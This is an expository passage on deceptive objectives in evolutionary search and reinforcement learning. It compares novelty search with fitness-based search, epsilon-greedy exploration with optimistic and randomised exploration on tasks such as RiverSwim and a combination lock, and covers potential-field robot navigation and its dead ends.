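Fitness in the maze is $f = 300 - d_g$, where $d_g$ is the straight-line distance from the robot's final position to the goal. Novelty also depends only on final positions, but it compares them with each other instead of with the goal. Both versions used the same NEAT settings, including a population of 250 and at most 250,000 evaluations per run. A third version gave every candidate a random score, so selection had no direction.

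Both maps have dead ends that lead towards the goal. On the medium map, the robot must weave through a more difficult passage to get closer than a dead end allows. On the hard map, the search has to pass through areas of much lower fitness first. Each version had 40 runs on each map.

| | Novelty | Fitness | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium map: runs solved | 40 | 40 | 21 |
| Medium map: average evaluations | 18,274 | 56,334 | not reported |
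| Hard map: runs solved | 39 | 3 | 4 |

(A later passage of *Abandoning Objectives* gives four successes for fitness on the hard map instead of three. The difference is too small to affect the conclusion.)

On the medium map, fitness-based search was slow but useful, since it solved the maze in every run while random selection solved it in about half. On the hard map, fitness-based search did no better than random selection. The successful novelty search runs on that map took 35,109 evaluations on average. Counting failed runs as well, novelty search needed about 42,000 evaluations per solution, while fitness-based search needed more than three million.

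The end points of typical runs fit this explanation. They cluster in the dead ends under fitness-based search but spread much more evenly through the maze under novelty search.

Gravina, Liapis and Yannakakis (2017), in *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence*, independently reran the comparison on the hard map and got a similar result. They ran each method 100 times, with a smaller budget of 75,000 evaluations. Novelty search solved the maze in 93 runs. Fitness-based search quickly reached a score of about 260 out of a possible 300 and then levelled off, with its best robots roughly 40 units short of the goal. On a new maze with more dead ends and a budget of 250,000 evaluations, novelty search succeeded in 85 runs and fitness-based search in none.

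Gravina and colleagues also tested surprise search, a method of their own that ignores the goal. It predicts where the robots will end up next by extrapolating from the last two generations, and rewards robots that finish far from those predictions. Surprise search solved both mazes in 99 of 100 runs. When the researchers replaced the predictions with random points in the maze, performance fell sharply. A search that ignores the objective therefore also needs some record of where it has been.

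Lehman and Stanley also report that, on the medium map, the networks that solved the maze had about 25 connections under novelty search and 67 under fitness-based search. They suggest that fitness-based search misses compact solutions because these lie behind deceptive regions. But NEAT's networks tend to grow during a run, and the fitness-based runs took three times as long to succeed, so the longer runs may explain some of the gap.

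Mazes of this kind remain a standard test. *Novelty Search with Cross-Task Collaborative Discovery* (2026) uses several of them and still defines behaviour as the robot's end position.

### Changing what counts as new

The end position is a convenient way to describe behaviour for comparison, since it has only two coordinates and success depends on it alone. Lehman and Stanley repeated the experiment on the hard map with other descriptions of behaviour to find out how much the result depended on this choice.

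Lehman and Stanley first made the description much longer by recording the robot's position 200 times during a run, which gives 400 numbers. Two robots that reach the same spot by different routes now count as different, so the search could in principle spend all its time finding new ways to wander. It still found the goal consistently, with no significant loss of speed. They attribute this to NEAT, which starts with small networks. Erratic routes generally need a more complex network, they argue, so NEAT finds simple routes first.

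Kistemaker and Whiteson (2011), in *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search*, offer another explanation. A robot's position halfway through a run may already be a good guide to where it will end up, in which case adding earlier positions to the description provides little new information. They compared descriptions with one position and with eight, using 70 runs for each. On the hard map, the earlier positions correlated strongly with the final one, and the longer description made no difference. On the medium map, the correlation was weaker and the longer description slowed the search.

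A third maze, shaped like a star, did not fit this pattern. Its correlation was only slightly higher than the medium map's, yet the longer description helped considerably. Kistemaker and Whiteson suspect that many robots got stuck in its narrow corridors, where different solutions ended in almost the same place and differed only in their routes.

Gomes and colleagues also cast some doubt on the importance of NEAT. With novelty search, a plain genetic algorithm that evolved only the connection strengths of a fixed network did about as well as NEAT, once they had chosen a suitable mutation rate. But they described behavior only by end position, so NEAT's progression from simple to complex networks may still help when the description is long.

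Lehman and Stanley also made the description coarser. They laid a grid over the maze and treated all robots that ended in the same square as identical. They tried 24 grids, from two squares to more than 16 million on a side, with 40 runs each. Of the 960 runs, only four failed to solve the maze within 500,000 evaluations. The four-by-four grid, which distinguishes 16 behaviours, was the slowest. It needed 117,107 evaluations on average, about three times as many as the search needed with exact positions.

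Selection cannot distinguish between robots in the same square, so the search drifts at random until one happens to cross into a less crowded square. That robot becomes the most novel candidate, and the search continues from there. The method therefore depends on mutations that can cross a square in reasonable time. Kistemaker and Whiteson found this in a simpler test on a grid of 100 by 100 cells. When a mutation could move a candidate by up to three cells in each direction, grouping the cells into squares two cells wide did no harm, but squares five cells wide slowed the search sharply. With larger mutations, the squares could be larger without harming the search.

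The most informative control measured novelty by fitness itself. A robot counted as novel if few others had finished at a similar distance from the goal, whether that distance was large or small. This version solved the hard map in 11 of 40 runs, more than search by ordinary fitness but far fewer than the 39 solved when novelty was measured by end position.

It failed more often because robots that stop at the same distance from the goal count as alike, even if one is in a dead end and another is on the correct route. Once many robots have ended in the dead end, a robot that stops at the same distance on the correct route no longer counts as new, and the search may discard a stepping stone to the goal. The four-by-four grid is very crude, but it always puts places on opposite sides of the maze in different cells.

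This also explains why preferring rare scores worked so well on the trap function and less well here. In a trap that covers the whole string, each score corresponds to one number of ones, so strings with equal scores are equally far from the goal. In the maze, two robots with the same score may have to travel very different distances to reach the goal.

### The walking robot

The maze was a favourable test for novelty search because the experimenters drew its walls to mislead a distance score. Lehman and Stanley therefore turned to a task that researchers already knew was difficult, getting a simulated two-legged robot to walk.

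The robot has six joint movements, two at each hip and one at each knee. Its feet are spheres without ankles, which makes balancing harder. The network's only two inputs signal whether each foot is touching the ground, so it has no information about the robot's posture. Its nodes keep an internal state that changes over time, which lets it produce the rhythm that walking needs. A trial lasts 15 simulated seconds or until the robot falls.

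Fitness was the square of the distance travelled from the start. To describe the robot's behaviour, Lehman and Stanley recorded the position of its centre of mass once a second. If the robot fell, they repeated its last position for the remaining seconds.

The trap in this task is falling forwards. Almost every early network makes the robot fall, and of the robots that fall, those that lunge forward travel farthest, so selection for distance improves the lunge. Walking requires the robot to alternate its legs while keeping its balance, and a robot that has learned only part of this is likely to fall sooner than one with a good lunge. Selection then removes the partial walker, along with the leg movements that might have led to walking.

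Under novelty search, a longer lunge has no special value once the population contains many lunges. Falling in a different direction or taking a clumsy step scores just as well. After the search has tried the various ways of falling, a robot can differ clearly from the others only by staying upright for longer. That requires something like walking, although the score does not reward walking itself.

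Over 50 runs, the best robots from novelty search travelled 4.04 metres on average, compared with 2.88 metres for fitness-based search. The longest distance was 13.7 metres for novelty and 6.8 metres for fitness. Only three of the 50 fitness runs produced a gait that covered more than four metres. About 80% of the novelty runs found a rhythmic gait, while more than 40% of the fitness runs settled on a non-rhythmic gait that took fewer than four steps.

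Each leg consists of two segments of 0.33 metres, so an average of 2.88 metres is more than a robot covers by toppling over. In many of the fitness runs, the robot had apparently learned to stumble forward for a few steps, which is a better local optimum than falling over but still not walking.

The difference between the averages is statistically significant, but much less dramatic than on the hard map. Novelty search also gave widely varying results. Some runs produced robots that walked very well but many did not, and the standard deviation was 2.57 metres, against 1.04 for fitness.

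Researchers who evolve walking robots usually help the search, for example by building in symmetry or a rhythm, or by making the task easier at first. Lehman and Stanley deliberately left out all such help. Novelty search outperformed a bare distance score, but the experiment doesn't show how it would compare with a carefully designed one.

The two methods also received different information. Novelty search used the robot's position at 15 moments, while fitness used only the total distance. Lehman and Stanley argue that fitness could not have used the extra positions without favouring a particular style of walking. But they did not test novelty search on this robot with only the end position, so part of novelty search's advantage may come from the extra positions rather than from ignoring the goal.

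### What the designer still has to know

Someone has to choose that description, and the choice can decide whether novelty search works. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) calls this choice the most challenging aspect of the method. A good description separates candidates that could lead to different places and groups together those that could not.

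Kistemaker and Whiteson made this idea precise with what they call descendant fitness probability, the chance that a candidate's descendants will have a given fitness after a given number of generations of mutation. The search should treat two candidates as one behaviour if they have the same probabilities, because exploring from both is redundant. If the probabilities differ greatly, merging the candidates may hide the more promising one.

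They tested this on the grid of 100 by 100 cells, where the search starts in one corner and has to reach the opposite one. With a candidate's position as its behaviour, novelty search needed 63,440 evaluations on average. The grid is symmetrical about the diagonal from start to goal, so they folded it along that line, treating each pair of mirrored cells as the same behaviour. The average fell to 27,427. Then they folded the grid along the other diagonal instead. This fold leaves as many distinct behaviours as the first, but it places the goal on top of the start, so reaching the goal counts as the same behaviour as never moving. Novelty search then succeeded in only 6 of 70 runs, even with two million evaluations per run.

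Irrelevant information also harmed the search. Each candidate in this test had three other points unrelated to the goal, and when the description included them, 29 of the 70 runs failed. These points could vary independently, unlike the positions along a robot's path in the hard maze, so they gave the search a vast number of new behaviours that did not help it reach the goal.

Kistemaker and Whiteson conclude that finding a good description of behaviour may be as hard as solving the original problem, and that novelty search depends on knowledge about fitness. This weakens the claim that novelty search ignores the objective, since using the end position in a maze already assumes that the end position is what matters. Still, the designer needs to know less for novelty search than for a good reward. The designer must know which features of behaviour are relevant, but not which values of those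 features lead towards the goal, and the distance score was wrong about those values on the hard map.

Lehman and Stanley warn readers not to conclude that novelty search is "better" than searching for an objective. They claim only that objectives are not the sole useful guide. Because novelty search does not reward refining a solution once it has found one, they suggest passing its results to an ordinary objective-based search or rewarding both novelty and fitness. They also doubt that it suits tasks such as classifying patterns, where nothing like walls or physics limits the possible behaviours. Novelty search rarely solved a version of the hard maze with some of its outer walls removed.

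Their closing advice is much bolder: "To achieve your highest goals, you must be willing to abandon them." The hard map does show that dropping the goal can take an algorithm from almost always failing to almost always succeeding. But Lehman and Stanley chose the maze because its objective was deceptive and the walking task because researchers already found it difficult, so the two experiments cannot show how often dropping an ambitious goal would help.

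## The view that the learner explores badly: chains, RiverSwim and combination locks

Lehman and Stanley kept the algorithm fixed and removed the objective, whereas many reinforcement learning researchers keep the reward and change how the learner explores. In their view, a reward that is highest at the goal is good enough, even if it has decoys along the way, because a learner that seeks out unfamiliar states will eventually reach the goal, find that it gives more reward than any decoy, and return to it.

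The clearest evidence comes from tasks small enough to analyse exactly. On some of them, a learner that explores by adding random noise to its behaviour needs time exponential in the length of the task, while one that plans its exploration needs only polynomial time.

### Exploring by random noise

Many reinforcement learning algorithms estimate the return from taking each action $a$ in each state $s$. This estimate is $Q(s,a)$, and the greedy action is the one with the highest estimate. If an action's estimate is so low that another action looks better, an agent that always takes the greedy action won't try the underestimated action again, so it can't correct the estimate.

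The usual remedy is epsilon-greedy exploration. At each step the agent takes the greedy action with probability $1 - \varepsilon$, and otherwise picks uniformly at random from all $A$ available actions. Each non-greedy action therefore has probability $\varepsilon / A$, which is 0.05 when $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and there are two actions. For robots, whose actions are continuous, designers often add Gaussian noise to the chosen action instead.

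Osband, Van Roy and colleagues call such methods dithering in *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017). They object that the random choices ignore how uncertain each estimate is, so the agent keeps testing actions it already knows to be bad. The noise is also independent from step to step. If a detour leads to reward only after $k$ consecutive moves against the greedy choice, the probability of making all $k$ by chance is $(\varepsilon/A)^k$.

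A more careful agent would try an unattractive action only if it could learn something from the result. Osband and colleagues call exploration myopic if the agent considers only what the next step will teach it. They recommend deep exploration, in which the agent accepts losses over several steps to reach a place where it can learn.

### A lock that pays for mistakes

Suppose a combination lock has two keys and a fixed code of ten presses, and each episode consists of ten presses. Entering the whole code correctly opens the lock and gives a reward of 1. Each wrong press gives an immediate reward of 0.01, but after one wrong press the lock can't open until the next episode. Getting every press wrong therefore earns 0.10, and any mix of right and wrong presses earns less than that. As a function of the whole sequence of presses, the total reward is a ten-bit trap function.

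Without the small rewards, the agent has no reason to prefer either key. If it breaks ties at random, it opens the lock once in 1,024 episodes on average.

With the small rewards, the agent learns within a few episodes that the wrong key gives more reward at every step, so the wrong key becomes the greedy choice. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the agent then presses the right key with probability 0.05 each time. It gets all ten right with probability $0.05^{10}$, or about once in 10 trillion episodes, which would take nearly four months at a million episodes per second. Opening the lock takes about ten billion times as many episodes as it would with no guidance.

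Adding more noise helps the agent find the code, but makes it worse at using the code afterwards.

| $\varepsilon$ | Chance of opening the lock while the greedy key is wrong | Chance once the agent has learned the code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 in 10 trillion | 60% |
| 0.5 | 1 in 1 million | 5.6% |
| 1 | 1 in 1,024 | 0.1% |

Designers often start with a high $\varepsilon$ and lower it during training. That would work on this lock, since a few thousand random episodes would probably include the code. On a twenty-step lock, the random phase would need about a million episodes.

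Deep Sea, a standard test of exploration, has much the same structure. The agent starts in the top left corner of a square grid and sinks one row per step, moving left or right as it goes. The treasure is in the bottom right corner, so the agent must move right at every step to reach it, and each move right carries a small penalty.

### RiverSwim

*An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes* (Strehl and Littman, 2008) uses a task called RiverSwim, in which the correct action usually fails, whereas in the lock it always works. Six states lie in a row along a river, and the agent starts near the left end. Swimming left, with the current, always works, and doing so in the leftmost state gives a reward of 5. Swimming right usually leaves the agent where it is, sometimes moves it one state up the river, and more rarely lets the current carry it back. The agent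 receives a reward of 10,000 for swimming all the way to the right end.

Suppose that each attempt to swim right moves the agent one state right with probability 0.35, leaves it in place with probability 0.60 and moves it one state left with probability 0.05. The table gives the average number of steps an agent needs to get from the leftmost state to the rightmost.

| How the agent chooses | 6 states | 12 states |
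|---|---|---|
| Always right | 16 | 36 |
| Left or right at random | about 1,000 | about 760,000 |
| Epsilon-greedy with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, when left is greedy | about 520 million | about $10^{19}$ |

Swimming left is the worse policy. With Strehl and Littman's discount factor of 0.95, collecting 5 at every step is worth 100 in total, while swimming right is worth more than 4,000 even counting only the first arrival at the far end. But the agent finds the small reward almost at once, and after that the greedy action, swimming left, undoes most of the progress the agent makes by chance.

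Strehl and Littman found in earlier work that a simple algorithm with epsilon-greedy exploration fails to learn RiverSwim quickly. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) uses a version of the task with a reward of 0.1 at the left end and 1 at the right, and notes that agents often settle on always swimming left.

### Optimism

In the lock, an agent can do far better by keeping a record of what it has tried. The agent's state is the number of presses so far and whether it has already made a mistake. That gives 19 states, ten without a mistake and nine with one. Each state has two keys, so there are 38 combinations of state and key to test.

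An agent can instead assume that every combination it has not tested leads to the full reward of 1, and plan its route on that assumption. Nothing it has tested so far yields more than 0.10 in total, so it heads for an untested combination as long as one remains. Each episode therefore tests at least one new combination, and the agent opens the lock within 38 episodes. A twenty-step lock takes it at most 78 episodes, while the epsilon-greedy agent's chance of opening the lock falls to about 1 in $10^{26}$ per episode.

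A myopic agent usually fails at the same task. Once it has tried both keys on the first press, it has nothing more to learn there, so it goes back to the key that gives a reward and never returns to the later steps of the code, where it still has something to learn.

The optimistic agent has an advantage over the bit-string algorithms, which saw only the score of a complete string. The agent can see that it has reached the seventh step of the code without a mistake, even though it has earned nothing yet. A search that saw only whether the lock had opened would have to try the 1,024 codes one after another. (An agent that knew what the small payments meant could work out the code in a single episode, because every payment marks a mistake. The payments carry all the information it needs, but a learner that maximises reward treats them as something to collect.)

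In RiverSwim one test of an action isn't enough, since most strokes to the right fail. Strehl and Littman therefore make the optimism shrink gradually. Their algorithm MBIE-EB counts how often it has taken each action in each state, $n(s,a)$, and uses these experiences to estimate the average reward $\hat R$ and the probabilities $\hat T$ of reaching each next state. It then solves the equations

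$$\tilde Q(s,a) = \hat R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \hat T(s' \mid s,a)\,\max_{a'} \tilde Q(s',a') + \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{n(s,a)}}$$

and takes the action with the highest $\tilde Q$. The last term is a bonus for unfamiliar actions, and $\beta$ sets its size. Because the value of each state depends on the states that can follow it, a large bonus at the far end of the river also raises the value of every stroke that leads there. An agent can therefore swim through a stretch of river it knows well in order to reach one that it doesn't.

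The proof that this works relies on $\beta$ being large enough that the estimates $\tilde Q$ are very probably at least as high as the true values of the best policy. It then considers two cases. If the agent follows its plan and stays among familiar states, its estimates there are accurate, so the plan's true value is close to its estimated value and the plan is nearly optimal. If the agent reaches unfamiliar states, it gains experience of them, and this can happen only a limited number of times before every state is familiar.

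Strehl and Littman bound the number of steps on which the agent does worse than the best policy by more than a tolerance $\tau$. Leaving out constants and logarithms, with $S$ states and $A$ actions, the bound is

$$\frac{S^2 A}{\tau^3 (1-\gamma)^6}.$$

They tested two versions of their method and two older optimistic or planning-based algorithms, R-Max and E3, over the first 5,000 steps of learning on RiverSwim, and all four found the large reward. Their results come from the best settings found in a broad search, so comparing them with an untuned algorithm is somewhat unfair. But no setting of $\varepsilon$ could bring the epsilon-greedy agent in the table anywhere near 16 steps while left remains its greedy action.

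The bound is a poor guide to how long learning takes on a particular task. For six states, two actions and $\gamma = 0.95$, it is 4.6 billion steps even at the loosest tolerance the theorem allows. It is more useful for showing how difficulty grows with the number of states. Doubling the number of states multiplies the bound by four, but multiplies the epsilon-greedy time in the table by about 26 billion.

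The theoretical guarantee also requires far more exploration than the task does. With rewards scaled between 0 and 1, a guarantee at 90% confidence requires a $\beta$ above 30 on RiverSwim, but the best value in the experiments was 0.4. *Randomized Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with General Value Function Approximation* (2021) reports the same problem on a 12-state river, where the theoretical settings often led to cautious exploration and slow learning, so its experiments also use tuned settings.

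### One guess per episode

Osband and colleagues get deep exploration from randomness, but they apply the randomness differently. Their method, randomised value functions, keeps a range of value estimates that fit the data so far. Before each episode it draws one at random, and the agent acts greedily on it until the episode ends. The results narrow the range for the next draw. If an action's value is very uncertain, some draws will give it a high value, and the agent will try it in those episodes. The agent stops trying the action once the data rule out a high value.

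It matters that the agent keeps the same guess for the whole episode. Suppose it has worked out the first nine presses of the code but has never tested the right key on the tenth, and one draw in ten rates that last press highly enough for the agent to enter the full code. If the agent draws once per episode, it enters the full code about once in ten episodes. If it drew again before each press, it would need ten favourable draws in a row, which happens once in 10 billion episodes. Osband and colleagues make this criticism of a 1998 proposal by Dearden and colleagues, which also sampled value functions, but at every step.

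They also prove a bound on regret, the total reward the agent loses by not following the best policy from the start. Over $L$ episodes of $H$ steps each, the expected regret is at most on the order of

$$H\sqrt{S A H L},$$

leaving out logarithms. It grows more slowly than $L$, so the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero, and the dependence on the number of states and the length of an episode is polynomial. The bound applies to a version that stores a separate value for each state and action. It also averages over tasks drawn from a particular distribution, so it doesn't rule out slow learning on a specific task. Osband and colleagues call the result a sanity check, because they designed the method for problems too large for such a table.

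Researchers still test later methods of this kind on RiverSwim. *Provable and Practical* (2023) uses Langevin Monte Carlo to draw random value functions, adding noise to the gradient steps that fit the values. On a 12-state river with 40-step episodes, the method quickly learned a near-optimal policy, did about as well as an optimistic method, and beat three others.

### Three grid worlds

If dithering is so inefficient, it is odd that it works as often as it does. Dann, Mansour and colleagues (2022), in *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, point out that many of the best-known successes of reinforcement learning used nothing better, and try to work out which tasks it suits. (They call such methods "myopic", a word that Osband and colleagues reserve for agents that do consider what they will learn.)

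Their main example is one grid with three different reward functions. The agent has 13 steps per episode, just enough to reach the goal without a detour, and the best policy is the same for all three. In the first version, only reaching the goal gives a reward. In the second, small rewards also lie along the shortest path, and the agent collects each once. In the third, the small rewards lead to the bottom left corner, away from the goal.

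Dann and colleagues measure how easily an exploring agent can discover that its current greedy policy $\pi$ is not the best. They call the measure the myopic exploration gap. For a task with a table of states and actions, it is

$$\alpha = \max_{\pi',\; c \ge 1} \frac{V^{\pi'} - V^{\pi}}{\sqrt{c}},$$

where $V^{\pi}$ is the expected return of $\pi$ from the start and $\pi'$ is any other policy. The number $c$ must be large enough that the exploring agent takes every action in every state, at each step of the episode, at least $1/c$ times as often as $\pi'$ would, and likewise for $\pi$. A better policy therefore gives a large gap if it earns much more than the current one and if the agent's random moves often resemble it.

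The comparison can be with any better policy, not only the best. A slightly better policy nearby can give a larger gap than an excellent one that the agent would almost never find by chance. Breadcrumb rewards help by creating these nearby improvements.

When only the goal pays, an agent whose greedy action is wrong at every step reaches the goal with probability $(\varepsilon/A)^{H}$, where $H$ is the length of the episode. So $c$ is $(A/\varepsilon)^H$, and Dann and colleagues give the gap as

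$$\alpha = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{A}\right)^{H/2}.$$

With a breadcrumb every $B$ steps along the right path, any policy that isn't optimal misses at least one breadcrumb or the goal. Changing at most $B$ actions is enough to collect it, and doing so raises the return by at least $1/(2H)$. The gap is therefore

$$\alpha \ge \frac{1}{2H}\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{A}\right)^{B/2}.$$

The number of episodes the agent spends on bad policies grows with $1/\alpha^2$. The table shows both figures for $\varepsilon = 0.1$, four actions, 13 steps and a breadcrumb every two steps.

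| Reward | Gap $\alpha$ | $1/\alpha^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Goal only, worst greedy policy | $1.9 \times 10^{-11}$ | $2.7 \times 10^{21}$ |
| Breadcrumbs towards the goal | at least $9.6 \times 10^{-4}$ | at most 1.1 million |
| Breadcrumbs away from the goal, some still uncollected | at least $9.6 \times 10^{-4}$ | at most 1.1 million |
| Breadcrumbs away from the goal, all collected | $1.9 \times 10^{-11}$ | $2.7 \times 10^{21}$ |

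(The last column is only a scale for comparison. The full upper bound also multiplies it by $H^2$, by a measure of how complex the value estimates are, and by logarithms.)

The worst gap is the same with misleading breadcrumbs as with the sparse reward, but the breadcrumbs make the agent more likely to end up in the worst case. With the sparse reward, an agent that starts out with no preference moves at random and finds the goal after about $4^{13}$ episodes, or 67 million. With the misleading breadcrumbs, it quickly learns to go to the wrong corner, because each new crumb is only two moves away. By the time it has collected them all, its greedy action points the wrong way and it has reached the policy with the tiny gap. The same thing happens in the lock, which is why adding a small reward there increased the number of episodes from 1,024 to 10 trillion.

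Dann and colleagues also prove a lower bound. For a wide range of gaps, they construct a task on which epsilon-greedy exploration needs on the order of $S/\alpha^2$ episodes to get close to the best policy. A better proof therefore couldn't remove the dependence on the gap in the worst case.

The same measure explains some of dithering's successes. If an agent's actions don't affect which state comes next, as when a website chooses which advertisement to show each new visitor, then every policy passes through the same states. The gap is then at least $\sqrt{\varepsilon/A}$ times the reward that the current policy misses, or about 16% of it with the numbers above, regardless of the episode's length. Dithering also works well when changing a few actions is always enough to bring some improvement.

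Potential-based shaping does not change the gap for such tables, because the gap depends on the reward only through each policy's total return. The grid worlds therefore support the view that poor exploration is only partly to blame. A learner with a plan would solve all three versions, but better intermediate rewards would also let a learner without one succeed.

### What a plan costs when there are too many states

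A guarantee that is polynomial in the number of states can still be weak, because the number of states often grows exponentially with some other quantity. The task on which Trott and colleagues' agent learned to stop switching pixels has a 13×13 grid, which can show $2^{169}$ different pictures, about $7 \times 10^{50}$, far too many for an agent to test each one.

Computation is a problem well before that point. Algorithms such as R-Max and MBIE solve their internal model of the task again and again as they learn. Strehl, Li and Littman (2012) describe this as an obstacle to using them on large problems, and propose versions that update the model's values gradually, with only slightly weaker guarantees. Dann and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody knew how to run the provably efficient methods in a reasonable time with large neural networks and other general ways of estimating values. Those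 methods require solving difficult optimisation problems or sampling from complicated distributions, whereas epsilon-greedy exploration needs only a random number at each step.

Practitioners therefore use approximations. The most common is to add a bonus to the reward for states that look unfamiliar. An agent that works from camera images rarely sees exactly the same one twice, so it can't rely on counting visits. It uses a pseudo-count instead, which also rises when the agent visits similar states.

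Somebody has to decide what "similar" means, which is the problem that novelty search had with its description of behaviour. Osband and colleagues object that a bonus of this kind works well only if its notion of similarity suits the task, and that the agent doesn't learn this notion from the task. Planned exploration at scale therefore depends on some of the same knowledge as novelty search, although it keeps the reward and so still recognises the goal when it gets there. (Go-Explore, which stores promising states and returns to them before exploring further, also has to decide which states count as the same.)

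Whitney, Bloesch and colleagues (2021), in *Decoupled Exploration and Exploitation Policies for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, identify two further problems with bonuses. The first is that the agent maximises the wrong reward as long as the bonus is above zero. On a 40×40 grid, they gave each learner 20 episodes of data from a skilled policy. An ordinary value learner soon went straight to the goal, but the learner with a bonus kept exploring. The second problem is that the bonus changes constantly, while the agent learns from stored experiences that carry outdated bonuses. An agent may find the most novel state and stay there for the rest of the episode, even though the state stops being novel after the first few visits.

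The DEEP algorithm trains two policies on the same data. One maximises only the task's reward, and the other maximises only an exploration bonus, which DEEP recalculates each time it trains on an experience. During training, the agent favours actions that both policies rate highly. After training, it uses only the task policy.

They tested DEEP on a trap in a simulated hallway, where the agent steers a small ball. A goal near the start pays at most 0.1, and another at the far end pays 1. Soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used algorithm that keeps its actions varied but doesn't seek out new states, settled at the near goal. With DEEP added, it found the near goal, moved on and reached the far one. The reward was the same in both cases, so this is direct evidence that better exploration can remove a trap.

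Whitney and colleagues then compared the methods on four standard simulated control tasks and on harder versions with sparse rewards and a narrow range of starting positions. They ran each method eight times per task. On the standard tasks, SAC with an ordinary bonus did much worse than SAC alone on two and matched it on the others. On the harder versions, the bonus improved results on two of the tasks and worsened them on the other two. DEEP never did worse than SAC and learned much faster on the harder versions.

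These results help explain why so many practitioners kept using random noise. Whitney and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Taiga and colleagues in which no bonus method outperformed epsilon-greedy exploration across the Atari games as a whole. The standard control tasks also make undirected exploration look more effective than it is, because their designers adjusted each task until at least one existing algorithm could solve it.

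Whitney and colleagues also built a hallway where their own method, DEEP, does worse than SAC. The hallway has a single, very small goal close to the start. SAC's random movements covered the area near the start thoroughly and soon hit the goal, while DEEP explored the rest of the hallway and found the goal later. Covering new ground quickly helps when the goal is far away, but the goal may be close.

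### Traps for deep agents

In 2019, a deep reinforcement learning agent could still fall into a trap about as simple as the lock. In *"Superstition" in the Network*, Bontrager, Khalifa and colleagues (2019) trained the algorithm A2C on small video games they had designed to mislead it. A2C learns from the screen image and has no mechanism for seeking out new states. In DeceptiCoins, the agent chooses between two paths to the exit and can't switch afterwards. One path has a few gold coins at the beginning, and the other has more coins farther away.

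The three levels of the game pose the same choice on increasingly large maps. The agent learned the better path on the first level and, after several times as much training, on the second. On the third, the increase in size alone made it settle for the nearby coins, with an average score of 2.0. The best of six planning programs scored 4.0 on that level.

Five of the six planning programs also scored 2.0 or less on the third level, even though they could simulate moves before making them. They had only 40 milliseconds per move, which limited how far ahead they could look.

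In Invest, another of the games, learning made the agent worse. The agent can give points to any of three bankers and get more back later. One banker, for example, takes 7 points and returns 15 after 60 time steps. At first the agent bumped into the bankers by accident and scored fairly well. It then learned that it lost points when it touched a banker, and its score fell as it stopped visiting them one by one.

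Later the agent went back to the banker with the shortest delay, but only after developing an odd habit of investing, running to the far corner of the screen, waiting there and coming back when the payment arrived. The walk took about as long as the delay, and the agent had apparently learned to connect the payment with reaching the corner. Its average score was 69.6, compared with 190 for the best planning program. Exploration was only part of the difficulty, because an agent that tries the right action must still connect it with a much later reward.

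More recent work looks for ways to give deep agents, with little extra computation, the optimism that is easy to build into a small table. The simplest way to do this in a table is to start every estimate at a high value. On the board with the U-shaped wall, starting every estimate at zero happens to have the same effect. Every move there except entering the goal earns a negative reward, so the learner overrates nearly every move it hasn't tried. In the pocket at D3, its estimates for familiar moves keep falling until untested moves elsewhere look better, and it finds its way out without any random noise.

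A neural network doesn't preserve high starting values in this way. Changing its estimate for one state also changes its estimates for others, so those for unvisited states may drift anywhere. *Space-sampled Value Decay* (Störck, Hartmann and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by repeatedly picking states at random, visited or not, and pulling the network's estimates for them slightly towards a fixed baseline. For the table version of the method, the paper proves that the estimate for an action the agent never takes approaches the baseline if the pull continues. If the baseline is as high as the largest possible return, the estimates for unvisited states stay high and the agent goes to explore them.

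They developed the method mainly to help agents forget outdated information when their surroundings change, and tested its use for exploration only briefly. They report that an optimistic baseline drives exploration on three tasks: RiverSwim, Deep Sea and a version of Mountain Car, in which a weak car has to back away from a hilltop to gain enough speed to reach it. All three have states that a program can easily generate at random. Störck and colleagues acknowledge that this is much harder with camera images, or when it is unclear which combinations of numbers describe a possible situation.

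## The view that the reward was badly built: distance to the goal and dead ends

In Dann and colleagues' grid worlds, moving the small rewards onto the right path let an agent that explores by random noise reach the goal. This supports a third view of deception, that the fault lies in how the designer measured progress. On the board with the U-shaped wall, D3 is three cells from the goal in a straight line but eleven moves away, and the reward uses the straight-line distance. A reward based on a better measure would remove the trap, and even a simple learner could follow it to the goal.

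Roboticists met this problem in the 1980s, when they began to steer robots with a number that falls as the goal gets closer.

### Potential fields

Khatib (1986), in *Real-Time Obstacle Avoidance for Manipulators and Mobile Robots*, proposed moving a robot by imaginary forces, with the goal pulling it and obstacles pushing it away. Both forces come from an artificial potential field, which assigns a number to every position. The robot moves in the direction in which this number falls fastest. If $x_g$ is the goal and $\rho$ is the distance from the robot to the nearest point of an obstacle, the field is

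$$U(x) = \frac{k}{2}\,|x - x_g|^2 + \frac{\eta}{2}\left(\frac{1}{\rho} - \frac{1}{\rho_0}\right)^2.$$

The constants $k$ and $\eta$ set the strength of the two forces. The second term applies only within a distance $\rho_0$ of the obstacle and grows without limit near its surface, which keeps the robot from touching the obstacle. Reversing the field's sign gives a dense reward for approaching the goal and staying clear of obstacles.

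The method needs no planning, so it is fast. Khatib's system updated its commands to a robot arm 225 times a second and could avoid moving obstacles. But he acknowledged that in cluttered surroundings the field can have local minima, where the robot stops before reaching the goal.

Whether an obstacle creates such a trap depends on its shape. Suppose the robot is in front of an obstacle, on the line to the goal, where the pull towards the goal and the push from the obstacle cancel. If the obstacle is a disc and the robot drifts slightly to one side, the push turns outwards and the pull turns inwards. Because the centre of the disc is closer than the goal, the push turns more sharply, and the robot slides around the disc. In front of a wide flat wall, the nearest point of the wall is always straight ahead, so the push doesn't turn and the pull brings the robot back to where it was. Inside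 a U-shaped wall, the sides also push it back.

Koren and Borenstein (1991), in *Potential Field Methods and Their Inherent Limitations for Mobile Robot Navigation*, describe such dead ends as the best-known problem with potential fields. They tested their own version on a mobile robot called CARMEL and found that a doorway can also stop it. The posts on either side both push the robot, and together they push it straight back from the opening. Depending on how strong the pull toward the goal is, the robot may turn away from an open door. Straight-line distance alone would have taken it through, so the trap here comes from the term meant to keep the robot safe.

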